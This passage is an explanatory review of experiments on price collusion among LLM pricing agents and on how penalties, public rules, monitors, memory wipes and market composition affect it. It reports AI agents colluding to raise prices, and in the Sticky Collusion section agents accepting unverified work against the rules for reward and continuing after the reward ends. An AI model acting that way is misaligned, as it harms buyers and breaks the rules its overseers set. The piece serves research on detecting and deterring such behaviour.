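Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) compared the effects of models and instructions in a market run by agents. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes, and agents then negotiated trades for them. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

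The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about what their owners wanted. When an agent ranked two books for its owner, its ranking matched the owner's 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Telling agents to bargain harder cannot give them this information.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded their owners' real possessions at real prices. Each agent's prompt was based on an interview about its owner's asking prices and preferred negotiating style. Two markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, and two mixed it with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average, buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, and negotiating instructions made little difference.

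These results do not contradict the large effects of prompts on pricing agents. Telling an agent to haggle aggressively changes how it pursues a goal it already has, while telling it to avoid collusion rules out some ways of making money. The experiments also measured different things. A stronger negotiator can win a better deal at the other side's expense without changing how competitive the market is. Whether the model or the instructions matter more also depends on which models and instructions the researchers chose. If GPT-5.4 and the small DeepSeek model had been the only choices, the model would have determined whether telling agents to avoid collusion worked at all.

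### Who would write the instructions

Instructions take almost no effort to add. One sentence removed all of GPT-5.4's excess profit, and nobody had to estimate demand, measure the agents' patience or collect a fine. A firm that wants to compete and uses a capable model can start by adding that sentence. It should still check the resulting prices, because the same words had the opposite effect on the small DeepSeek model.

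Most sellers have a financial reason not to take this step. In the steering experiment, each firm earned about 27.4 per period without steering, 22.4 when steered towards competition and 31.2 when steered towards collusion. Sellers as a group would therefore lose 18% by steering towards competition and gain 14% by steering towards collusion. A vendor that sells pricing software to all of them has the same incentive, since its customers will compare profits.

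Fear of legal liability gives a firm some reason to add an instruction forbidding collusion to its agent's prompt, but not necessarily to make sure it works. A firm using the small DeepSeek model could show a court this instruction even while its customers paid more than before. Riemer and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should judge agents by the prices and profits they produce in tests, and withdraw approval if the firm later changes the prompt or retrains the model.

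Model developers have different incentives because they may serve both sides of a transaction. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how to represent a client without crushing the other side. A developer whose customers include both buyers and sellers has some reason to limit how hard its models bargain. It also has a reason to keep those limits mild, because a customer whose agent concedes too much can switch to a competitor's model.

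## Fines, damages and enforced rules

Sellers have little reason to make their own agents compete, so an authority may have to make high prices less profitable, most obviously through fines. Economists who studied human cartels found that a fixed fine may not lower a cartel's price at all.

### Why damages can lower a price that fines leave alone

Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, modelled a cartel that worries about arousing suspicion. Its price eventually settles at a steady level, which is lower when detection is more likely or when the cartel must pay damages that are a larger multiple of the harm it caused. The size of a fixed fine does not affect this level.

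Suppose a cartel keeps its price steady, and in each period an authority catches it with probability φ and fines it F. The expected fine is φF per period at any steady price, so it reduces profit by the same amount at each one and doesn't change which earns the most.

This argument depends on what arouses suspicion. In a related model, Harrington (2003) assumes that large price movements do, so a high price is no riskier than a low one once it has stopped moving. A fixed fine can then slow the rise in price but not change its final level. The fine would matter more if high prices were themselves suspicious. A large enough fine can also stop firms from forming a cartel.

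Damages are different because they grow with the overcharge, the gap between the cartel's price and a benchmark. In the standard pricing game, suppose two firms agree on a price p and each sells q units. Let k be the probability of detection times the damage multiple. If the benchmark is the competitive price, each firm expects to earn

(p − 1)q − k(p − 1.473)q.

The table shows the price that maximises this amount, ignoring changes over time. The benchmark in the last column is the production cost of 1.

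| k | Best cartel price, benchmark 1.473 | Best cartel price, benchmark 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.925 | 1.925 |
| 0.2 | 1.89 | 1.925 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.925 |
| 0.8 | 1.62 | 1.925 |
| 0.9 | 1.473 | 1.925 |

With a benchmark of 1, the firms pay more but don't lower their price. Damages then take a fixed share k of profit, leaving (1 − k)(p − 1)q, so the price that maximises profit also maximises what remains. Harrington likewise finds that a cartel charges more when the authority calculates damages from a more competitive benchmark. Lowering the benchmark adds a charge on every unit sold, which the cartel can reduce by selling fewer units at a higher price.

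*Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004) shows that antitrust law can make cartels more stable and so allow higher prices. One possible reason is that a sudden price cut looks suspicious, so a member that cheats risks exposing the cartel and paying the penalty itself.

### A penalty that agents see only as lower profit

Garra turned Harrington's idea of damages into a penalty for LLM agents. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, built like those of Fish and colleagues, played the standard pricing game for 300 periods. Each treatment had seven runs with the profitability prompt and seven with the sales prompt. Under the penalty, the profit that a firm sees in its records is

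π − φX.

- **π** is the firm's ordinary profit.
- **X** is its accumulated overcharge. In each period, the firm keeps 90% of its previous X and adds 15% of the current overcharge, which is (p − 1.473) times the number of units sold. Prices below 1.473 add nothing.
- **φ** is the probability of detection. It is zero for the first 24 periods. After that it is 0.02, plus 0.8 times the amount by which the average collusion index of the last 25 periods exceeds 0.2, plus half of any rise in the index since the previous period. It cannot exceed 1.

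The regulator subtracts this expected amount in every period instead of imposing an occasional random fine.

For example, suppose both firms charge 1.730 for a long time, which gives a collusion index of 0.569. The probability of detection is 0.02 + 0.8 × (0.569 − 0.2) = 0.315. Each firm sells 42.7 units, so its overcharge is 0.257 × 42.7 = 11.0 per period, and X settles at 0.15 × 11.0/(1 − 0.9) = 16.5. The penalty is therefore 0.315 × 16.5 = 5.2, which reduces the firm's profit from 31.2 to 26.0. The same calculation for other steady prices gives:

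| Price of both firms | φ | X | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.600 | 0.08 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 26.5 |
| 1.650 | 0.17 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 26.9 |
| 1.730 | 0.31 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| 1.925 | 0.66 | 24.7 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

Garra compared this penalty with two other interventions. One added a warning to the prompt that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and that sustained high prices could lead to penalties. The other added a third seller that set its price at random. The next table shows the results over the last 50 periods.

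| Intervention | Price, profitability prompt | Index | Runs above the competitive price | Index, sales prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | −0.166 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | −0.044 |
| Hidden damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | −0.091 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | −0.571 |

The penalty brought the average price close to the competitive level, although nobody told the agents about it. Garra searched their plans for terms such as "penalty", "fine" and "regulat" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The search matched phrases about the "severe penalty for being undercut" by a competitor, or the need to "refine" a strategy.

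An agent can react to a penalty without knowing about it. Its record lists past prices and profits, and once the penalty has built up, a price of 1.925 earns 17.4 instead of 33.7. An agent that returns to the prices that earned the most will therefore avoid 1.925. A careful agent could have discovered the penalty, because the profit in its record no longer equalled its margin times its sales.

Even with the penalty, firms could still earn more by charging high prices together. Two firms that understood the formula would both charge about 1.65 and earn 26.9 each, well above the competitive profit of 22.3. The agents charged less, 1.508 on average, so they did not find the best joint price under the new rules. The penalty may have disrupted their coordination, or they may have cut prices further than they needed to when profits fell.

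The average also hides differences between runs. A firm that always charged 1.508 would lose only about 0.2% of its profit to the penalty, but the firms with the profitability prompt lost 4.7% on average in the last 50 periods, so some of them must have kept charging much more. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used seven runs per treatment, one model and one set of penalty parameters. Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts within each treatment, not the penalty with no penalty.

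### Warnings and a third seller

The warning worked less well than the penalty, but it cost nothing to enforce and removed more than half of the excess in the index. Other agents have responded less consistently to warnings. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the small DeepSeek model's profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.28 when its prompt said that the government was monitoring its behaviour, but stayed at 0.44 when the prompt said that the government was monitoring its thoughts. When the prompt also hinted that the agent should cooperate with its competitor, the index was 0.32 without the warning about thoughts and 0.62 with it. The estimates are imprecise, but they give regulators little reason to rely on warnings alone.

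Under the sales prompt, prices started below the competitive level and rose slightly after both the warning and the penalty. With seven runs, either increase could be due to chance. Still, an authority that wants low prices should check whether a market has a problem before intervening.

The third seller had the largest effect. In each period, it drew a price between about 1.43 and 1.52, so it did not aggressively undercut the others. Adding it lowered the competitive price for the two LLM sellers from 1.473 to 1.389 and their joint monopoly price from 1.925 to 1.563. Garra calculates the index from these new benchmarks. Under both prompts, the LLM sellers charged less than even the new competitive price. They could have earned more by raising their prices, so Garra does not treat this as an ideal result.

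With the profitability prompt, an agent's price normally followed the other agent's previous price. This continued under the hidden penalty, at a lower price level, but almost disappeared when the third seller joined. The agents also mentioned price wars 160 times with the third seller, compared with 503 under the warning and 670 under the penalty. However, a third seller also adds ordinary competition, and the effect of that cannot be separated from the effect of disrupted coordination. Other changes in who takes part in a market raise the same problem.

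### Public rules with escalating fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested public rules instead of a hidden penalty, and regularly notified each firm of its standing under those rules. They used the Cournot game in which LLM agents had previously divided a market between them. Two firms each make two goods, one at a cost of 40 a unit and the other at 50. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity.

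At the equilibrium of a single round, each firm sells 46.7 units of its cheaper good and 26.7 of the other, and earns 1,444. If the firms divide the market so that each makes only its cheaper good, each sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800, or 356 more per round.

The rules form what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a governance graph. It lists the legal states that a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them:

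| State | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | – |
| Warning | Public notice, no payment | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least 200 | Consecutive rounds of improved behaviour |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

A program called the Oracle, which uses fixed thresholds and no language model, looks for evidence in the market's public records. The evidence includes firms changing their quantities in the same direction at once, quantities staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a market, and firms concentrating on one good. When the evidence crosses a threshold, the Oracle opens a case. A second program, the Controller, then moves the firm to the next state if the published rules allow it and records the decision. Neither program changes the quantities an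 agent proposes, except that a suspended firm cannot produce.

In every round, each agent reads a notice with its status, any penalties it has paid, the other firm's status, and advice on how to recover. A firm under review might read that it has completed one clean round and needs one more.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, S is the cost of the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is 356. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 costs 630, so it deters a self-interested firm if p is at least 0.56. For fines of 75% and 100%, the required probability falls to 0.26 and 0.20.

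These fines take a share of profit, but they can still change behaviour, unlike the damages based on production cost in the earlier example. A firm pays only when there is evidence that it is dividing the market, so it can avoid the fine by competing.

The researchers compared these rules with no regulation and with a written ban in the prompt on collusion, market division and restricting output. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 (complete division of the market) by how far the firms exceeded the competitive levels of specialisation and market concentration.

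| | No regulation | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. By contrast, an instruction to avoid collusion was enough to bring GPT-5.4 to the competitive price in the Bertrand game. Written rules may work better with more capable models, but the games also differ. Some specialisation is legitimate when costs differ, so an agent may not recognise market division.

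The results do not show whether the fines themselves caused the improvement, because the notices in every round also instructed agents to "diversify across commodities" and included feedback on whether they were making progress. The prohibition was a fixed text without this feedback. Testing the same notices without fines would show how much of the effect came from the money.

The threat of a fine also didn't prevent most violations. The regulator acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. If the agents had weighed the fines against the gain from colluding, as the condition assumes, the regulator would rarely have had to impose penalties that were strong enough to deter them. The rules seem to have worked by repeatedly correcting agents after they started to divide the market.

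The thresholds may also determine how competitive the market becomes. To recover, firms had to bring concentration, measured as the sum of squared market shares, down to 0.65. A firm could do this while still selling 77% of its cheaper good, compared with 64% at the equilibrium. Under enforced rules, concentration averaged 18% above the equilibrium level, or about 0.63, just under the limit. This could be a coincidence, since runs varied widely, but agents that face no sanction below a threshold have no reason to go much further. The score is also based on the same kind of evidence that the Oracle monitors.

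### Fines set by a language model

Riemer and colleagues had much less success with fines. In the standard pricing game, they added a "Warden", a copy of the small DeepSeek model that received the firms' prices and profits and set a fine for each one. They ran each condition 20 times, with either two or three firms.

| Sellers and instruction | Profit index without fines | Profit index with fines | Fines as a share of profit |
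|---|---|---|---|
| Two, maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.39 | 4.2% |
| Three, maximise profit | 0.15 | 0.31 | 2.8% |
| Two, collude | 0.61 | 0.56 | 4.1% |
| Three, collude | 0.64 | 0.75 | 2.8% |

The fines slightly lowered the index with two sellers and raised it with three, but the uncertainty ranges overlap in every row. Riemer and colleagues contrast this small effect with the larger improvement in the Cournot experiment. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

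| | Hidden damages | Enforced rules | Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Bertrand | Cournot | Bertrand |
| Who sets the penalty | A fixed formula | Fixed public rules | A small language model |
| Size of the penalty | Up to 48% of profit at a steady monopoly price | 35% to 100% of a round's profit | About 3% to 5% of profit on average |
| What agents learn about it | Only lower profit | Status, payments and how to recover | Lower profit |
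| Agents' model | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Three larger commercial models | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |

The game alone does not explain the results, because Garra's penalty worked in the same Bertrand game as the Warden's. A penalty can also work when agents don't know the rules, since Garra's was hidden. Knowing the rules may still help, but none of these experiments compared hidden and public versions of the same penalty.

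The small size of the fines is a better explanation. The Warden's prompt included instructions to fine firms as little as possible and to have minimal impact on their profitability. Without fines, two sellers earned 5.1 more per period than the competitive profit. A 4.2% fine cost them only about 1.1, so high prices would have remained worthwhile even if the Warden had fined only high prices.

However, the average payment is a poor measure of a penalty's strength, which depends on how much the penalty changes when the firm changes its price. Garra's agents also lost less than 5% of their profit on average, but their penalty was close to zero near the competitive price and would have reached 48% at the monopoly price, so they could avoid most of it by charging less. An effective penalty may collect very little money because few firms do what it punishes.

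That depends on detection, and the Warden had to judge for itself which prices were too high. Fines unrelated to price would have given the sellers no reason to lower their prices. Riemer and colleagues report the average fine but not how closely fines followed prices.

Another likely reason is that the small DeepSeek model playing the sellers followed instructions poorly, so it may not have responded to a well-designed fine either. Testing it under Garra's formula would help separate this explanation from the weakness of the fines. The Warden experiment shows that small, discretionary fines had little effect on a weak model, but it is not good evidence against larger fines with clear rules.

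### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Garra and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues introduced their rules at the start of each game, before the agents had established a way of colluding. An authority that discovers a cartel must instead undo an existing pattern. In theory, an incentive that rules out an equilibrium should do so whatever happened before, but LLM agents receive past behaviour as part of the input to every new decision, so it may still influence them.

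In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether removing an incentive ends the behaviour it produced. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the complete log of that work. But the logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and messages were limited to 200, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything.

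Agents received 10 points each time they correctly judged whether the other agent's work was right. Most of the work was right, so accepting usually earned more than rejecting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. Once a pair had done this twice, he saved its history and continued it in several versions, changing one thing in each. He used 15 histories from each of the three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

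| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents that had never received a reward did not collude at all, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion, which then continued without it. One Gemini agent wrote that it was "torn" now that there were no rewards, but accepted anyway.

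The penalty deducted 10 points each time an agent accepted work without a complete log. On its own, it had no statistically significant effect on any model. This is limited evidence against fines, because the penalty only cancelled the 10-point reward for accepting correct work. An agent that accepted correct work without a complete log received 0 points, the same as if it had rejected the work. If 90% of the work was correct, accepting this way would earn −1 point on average and rejecting would earn 1. The agents had only four episodes to discover this small difference, and a penalty of 50 points might have worked better.

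When an audit message explained the penalty by naming the violation, collusion fell sharply for GPT-6-Luna and somewhat for DeepSeek, while the smaller fall for Gemini could be due to chance. This suggests that an authority should tell agents why it is penalizing them, although Garra's agents responded to an unexplained penalty.

Memory kept the collusion going. Wiping all of the agents' memory ended collusion in every history, but removing only part of it often did not. Without their past messages, GPT-6-Luna agents stopped colluding, Gemini agents continued in 45% of episodes, and DeepSeek agents continued in all of them. In a small trial with GPT-6-Luna, collusion lasted only as long as the agents could remember rewarded episodes.

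When Cahyono took histories from before the pair first colluded and changed the rule to allow summaries, the agents switched from rejecting to accepting almost immediately, so they were not simply repeating their past actions. Agents that had colluded seem to have learned that a summary was good enough and kept acting on that belief.

When one agent in a pair was replaced, the other kept the belief. Once the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer always refused such work. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept it too. Collusion formed again within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs.

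Removing the original cause worked best. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and gave one of them faulty work. With no monitor or penalty, the other agent accepted that work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. The cause in this game was a rule that nobody could follow, and fixing it made honest work possible. But a cartel has no equally simple fix, because its members gain from high prices even when they are free to compete.

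Cahyono also tried two markets, including the standard Bertrand game, but neither provided a usable test of persistence. New agents did not reliably start out competing, so he could not tell whether high prices after a change came from memory or from the agents' ordinary behaviour. In Tran and Yu's pricing test, however, a GPT-5.2 agent stopped following its recorded plan to punish price cuts once its goal changed. A direct change of goal may therefore override memory where a change in payoffs does not.

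### Designing a penalty to end an existing cartel

A penalty based on past behaviour can make an existing cartel harder to undo. Suppose two firms have charged the monopoly price for a long time and then both return to the competitive price. Under Garra's formula, they immediately lose their cartel profit but continue to pay for their past overcharges.

| Periods since the cut | Profit after penalty |
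|---|---|
| Before the cut | 17.4 |
| 1 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 22.2 |

Competing is eventually more profitable, but for the first seven periods it looks worse than continuing the cartel. An agent that tried a lower price for a few periods could easily conclude that the cut was a mistake and raise its price again. The delay does less harm when firms start out competing, because they have no past overcharges to pay for.

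A penalty that depended only on the current price would reward a price cut immediately. It would be less suited to compensating for past harm, so an authority might combine it with a separate payment for past overcharges that the firm's later behavior can't change. Another option is to tell agents when the penalty will end, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did with notices that gave the number of clean rounds a firm still needed.

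Erasing the agents' records is quicker, but the effect may not last if the incentive remains. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memories and left the reward in place, collusion returned within five episodes in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs, 4 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. Erasing a pricing agent's records would also remove what it had legitimately learned about demand. A regulator could instead require the firm to delete the agent's strategic notes and keep the sales data, but the DeepSeek agents' behaviour after partial deletion suggests this may not be enough.

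## Changing which agents take part in the market

Penalties, instructions and training act on agents that are already in the market. An authority or a platform can also influence which agents take part, for example by admitting new sellers or limiting how many sellers use the same software. This leaves the profit formula unchanged but changes each agent's incentives, because the profit from a high price depends on how rivals respond. Garra's random third seller lowered prices more than the hidden penalty did, although part of the drop was the ordinary effect of adding a competitor.

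Most pricing experiments, including the main one by Fish and colleagues, pair an agent with a copy of itself. Real firms will often face rivals with a different model, goal or set of data.

### Differences in patience, data and software

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues start from the permanent-retaliation rule and let the two sellers differ. Let C be a seller's profit when both charge the high price, D its profit when it undercuts, N its profit at the competitive price, and ρ the probability that the rival notices the cut. The seller keeps to the high price if

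δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

Both sellers must pass this test, so whether the high price can last depends on the less patient one. For the monopoly price in the standard pricing game, the threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices a price cut, 0.56 if it notices half the time, and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten.

The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, with δ given in the prompt. Each pair had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

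| Pair | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) | 1.801 | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 1.775 | 21% |
| One patient agent, one with δ = 0 | 1.619 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.576 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program with a fixed strategy | 1.506 | 2% |
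| Two agents with δ = 0 | 1.472 | 0% |

The fixed Q-learning program had the largest effect, but prices in the two Q-learning rows never settled. For those rows, Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two final prices, which understates the average. Among the pairs whose prices did settle, prices fell most when one agent could not see its rival's prices.

The result for patience may not be collusion, although it looks like a weakened form of it. Suppose a patient seller knows that its rival will always choose the best reply for the current period. By the demand formula, the patient seller earns the most by charging about 1.64, and the rival replies with about 1.55. These prices average 8% above the competitive price, even though neither seller threatens the other. The patient seller earns 23.7 instead of the competitive 22.3, and its rival earns 29.5. In the run that Keppo and colleagues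 describe in detail, the patient agent settled at 1.65 and the impatient one at 1.60.

The model predicts the direction of the data result but not its size. With δ at 0.95, two sellers could still sustain the monopoly price if they noticed only about one in 25 price cuts, and a seller can notice a large cut from its own lost sales. The agents' written reasoning suggests a simpler explanation. The agent without data on rival prices held its price at 1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to raise prices. The rival then undercut it at 1.55.

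The results were less reassuring in five runs of each pairing with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.925. Making one agent impatient lowered the average price to 2.00, and hiding the rival's prices from one lowered it to 2.09. Buyers paid less in both cases, but still more than the monopoly price. The sellers probably earned more too. If both charged the average price, each would earn 23.9 at 2.31 and 33.3 at 2.00.

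Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek agents. They compared prices in every market with the competitive price for two sellers, which made larger markets look closer to competition than they were. The next table uses the benchmarks that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
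| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. Five sellers charged 15% more than the competitive price for a market of that size, compared with the 3% that the paper reports. Even the 15% is based on the lowest price in the final period.

### Four models in one market

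In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee varied only the models that set the firms' prices. Four firms play the standard pricing game with the same prompt and the same 20-period record. Each firm uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano or DeepSeek Flash, all inexpensive models with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee tested all eleven markets that use one model for every firm, two models for two firms each, or a different model for each firm. Each market was run 20 times for 200 periods.

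The last column of the table gives the average profit index of the corresponding single-model markets, which is the value to expect if mixing models had no effect of its own.

| Market | Price | Profit index | Expected from single-model markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | – |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | – |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | – |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | – |
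| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT firms' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left the market, so the firms' negative index does not mean that they competed. The GPT firms also kept other firms' prices from settling. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT firms, compared with 102 of the 120 without them.

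Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models nearly stopped reacting. A Gemini firm that had just been newly undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude firm 18%. Prices therefore stayed at the level where the fall had stopped, and that level was usually higher when Gemini was present.

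The firms that followed a price increase gained more than the firm that led it. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. At those prices, a DeepSeek firm earns 19.7 per period and a Gemini firm 16.7. The Gemini firms could have earned 17.8 each by matching the lower price, provided the DeepSeek firms did not cut theirs again. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with one firm of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. An authority that looked for the firm that raised the price would often find one that gained little from it.

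The effects of particular pairings are uncertain. None of the seven mixing effects remains statistically significant on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, and the effect of pairing Gemini with GPT changed sign between two batches of ten runs. The most reliable effect is the fall seen in the market with one of each, which was almost the same in both batches and remains significant on a second test after correction.

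Lee concludes that mixing models does not reduce collusion by itself, while Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile. These conclusions are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Keppo and colleagues lowered prices by giving agents different goals, data or learning methods. When they changed only the size of the language model, prices barely moved, which agrees with Lee's conclusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that mixing models did not protect against collusion. Without regulation, pairs of different models scored 3.2 out of 4 for collusion on average, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model.

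The findings on the number of sellers are harder to reconcile. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell sharply when the number of sellers rose from three to four. However, four Claude or four Gemini agents captured most of the monopoly profit. The number of sellers needed to protect buyers seems to depend on the model, so a regulator could not set a safe minimum without testing the agents that firms use.

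### Requiring large firms to play best responses

An authority could also fix the behaviour of a few participants. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested this with GPT-4 agents that chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. In nine runs with two identical firms, the average price ranged from 110% to over 180% of the Nash equilibrium price and sometimes passed 200%. The abstract describes prices "up to 200% above Nash equilibrium levels", which would mean triple the equilibrium price, but the results show about double.

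When five firms held market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, prices were 12% to 32% above the equilibrium. The four larger firms held back production, which kept the price high. The smallest firm produced more than its equilibrium quantity, sold it at that high price, and earned more than twice its equilibrium profit.

The researchers then replaced the largest firm's agent with a program that always made the most profitable choice given what the other firms had produced in the previous period, known as a best response, and prices fell. When the two largest firms both followed this rule, prices were close to the equilibrium, and the smallest firm no longer produced far above its equilibrium quantity.

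In the two-firm Cournot game with b = 15, a firm loses profit by holding back output when its rival best-responds. If the firm cuts its quantity from the equilibrium level of 5 to 3.75, the rival raises its own to 5.625. The price rises only to 5.625, so the firm that held back earns 21.1 instead of 25, while its rival earns 31.6. An agent that learns from its profits will therefore stop holding back.

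The rule may work less well when firms choose prices. In the standard pricing game, when one seller raises its price, a best-responding rival raises its price too. The patient seller in the earlier example could exploit this response, bringing the average price to 8% above the competitive level. In the Cournot game, by contrast, a firm that plans ahead against a best-responding rival does best by producing more. It would produce 7.5, the rival would produce 3.75, and the price would fall from 5 to 3.75.

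The evidence from the five-firm market consists of three runs of each version. The best-response programs also knew the exact profit formula. A real firm would have to estimate it, and an authority would have to check that the firm had estimated it honestly. Deshpande and Jacobson acknowledge that the rule may be hard to enforce in a changing market.

### Human sellers among AI sellers

Some sellers may keep setting prices by hand. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, ask how far one such seller can lower the price. In their model, N sellers with no costs offer the same good, the cheapest seller makes the sale, and the buyer will pay up to 1. The AI agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. To represent a human with a simple, adaptive approach, they then switch one seller to a no-regret strategy,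 which over time earns about as much as the best fixed price or more.

A short argument gives the main result. Let u be the human's average profit. A fixed price p would have made the sale whenever every other seller charged more than p. Since no fixed price would have earned more than u, the other sellers' lowest price can exceed p at most u/p of the time. Averaging over all possible values of p, their lowest price is at most

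u + u·ln(1/u) = u(1 + ln(1/u)).

The profits of N sellers add up to at most 1, so the lowest earner gets at most 1/N in the original equilibrium. Because the original strategies are an equilibrium, that seller cannot gain by switching. Setting u = 1/N gives a price of at most (1 + ln N)/N.

| Sellers | Highest average price after the lowest earner switches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
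| 50 | 0.10 |

The bound falls at the same rate for any seller whose profit is no higher than the median, although it starts somewhat higher. One human therefore breaks a cartel in a large market, but may hardly affect a cartel of two sellers. Several humans help more, and with M of them the price is at most about M/e^(M−1), whatever the AI agents do. This limit is 0.74 for two humans, 0.41 for three and 0.20 for four.

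The result has two exceptions. The price can stay close to 1 if the seller that switches was earning the most, because the other sellers may be deterring one another more strongly than they deter that seller. It can also stay close to 1 in a market of any size if the AI agents adopt a new equilibrium that takes the human's strategy into account. Firms that retune their agents after a human enters would be closer to this second case.

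Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators might gain more from auditing sellers with lower profits than from focusing on the most profitable ones, while Deshpande and Jacobson recommend regulating the largest firms. They differ because they study different markets. In Collina and colleagues' pricing model, any seller can supply every buyer, so even a minor one can undercut a cartel. In Deshpande and Jacobson's Cournot market, the smallest firm was already producing more than its equilibrium quantity, but it was too small to bring the price down.

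Experiments with people offer some support for the idea that human sellers keep prices lower. Werner (2025) had people compete with self-learning pricing algorithms that were not language models. In two-firm markets, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. In three-firm markets, algorithms weakened competition when most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

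### Auctions with LLM bidders

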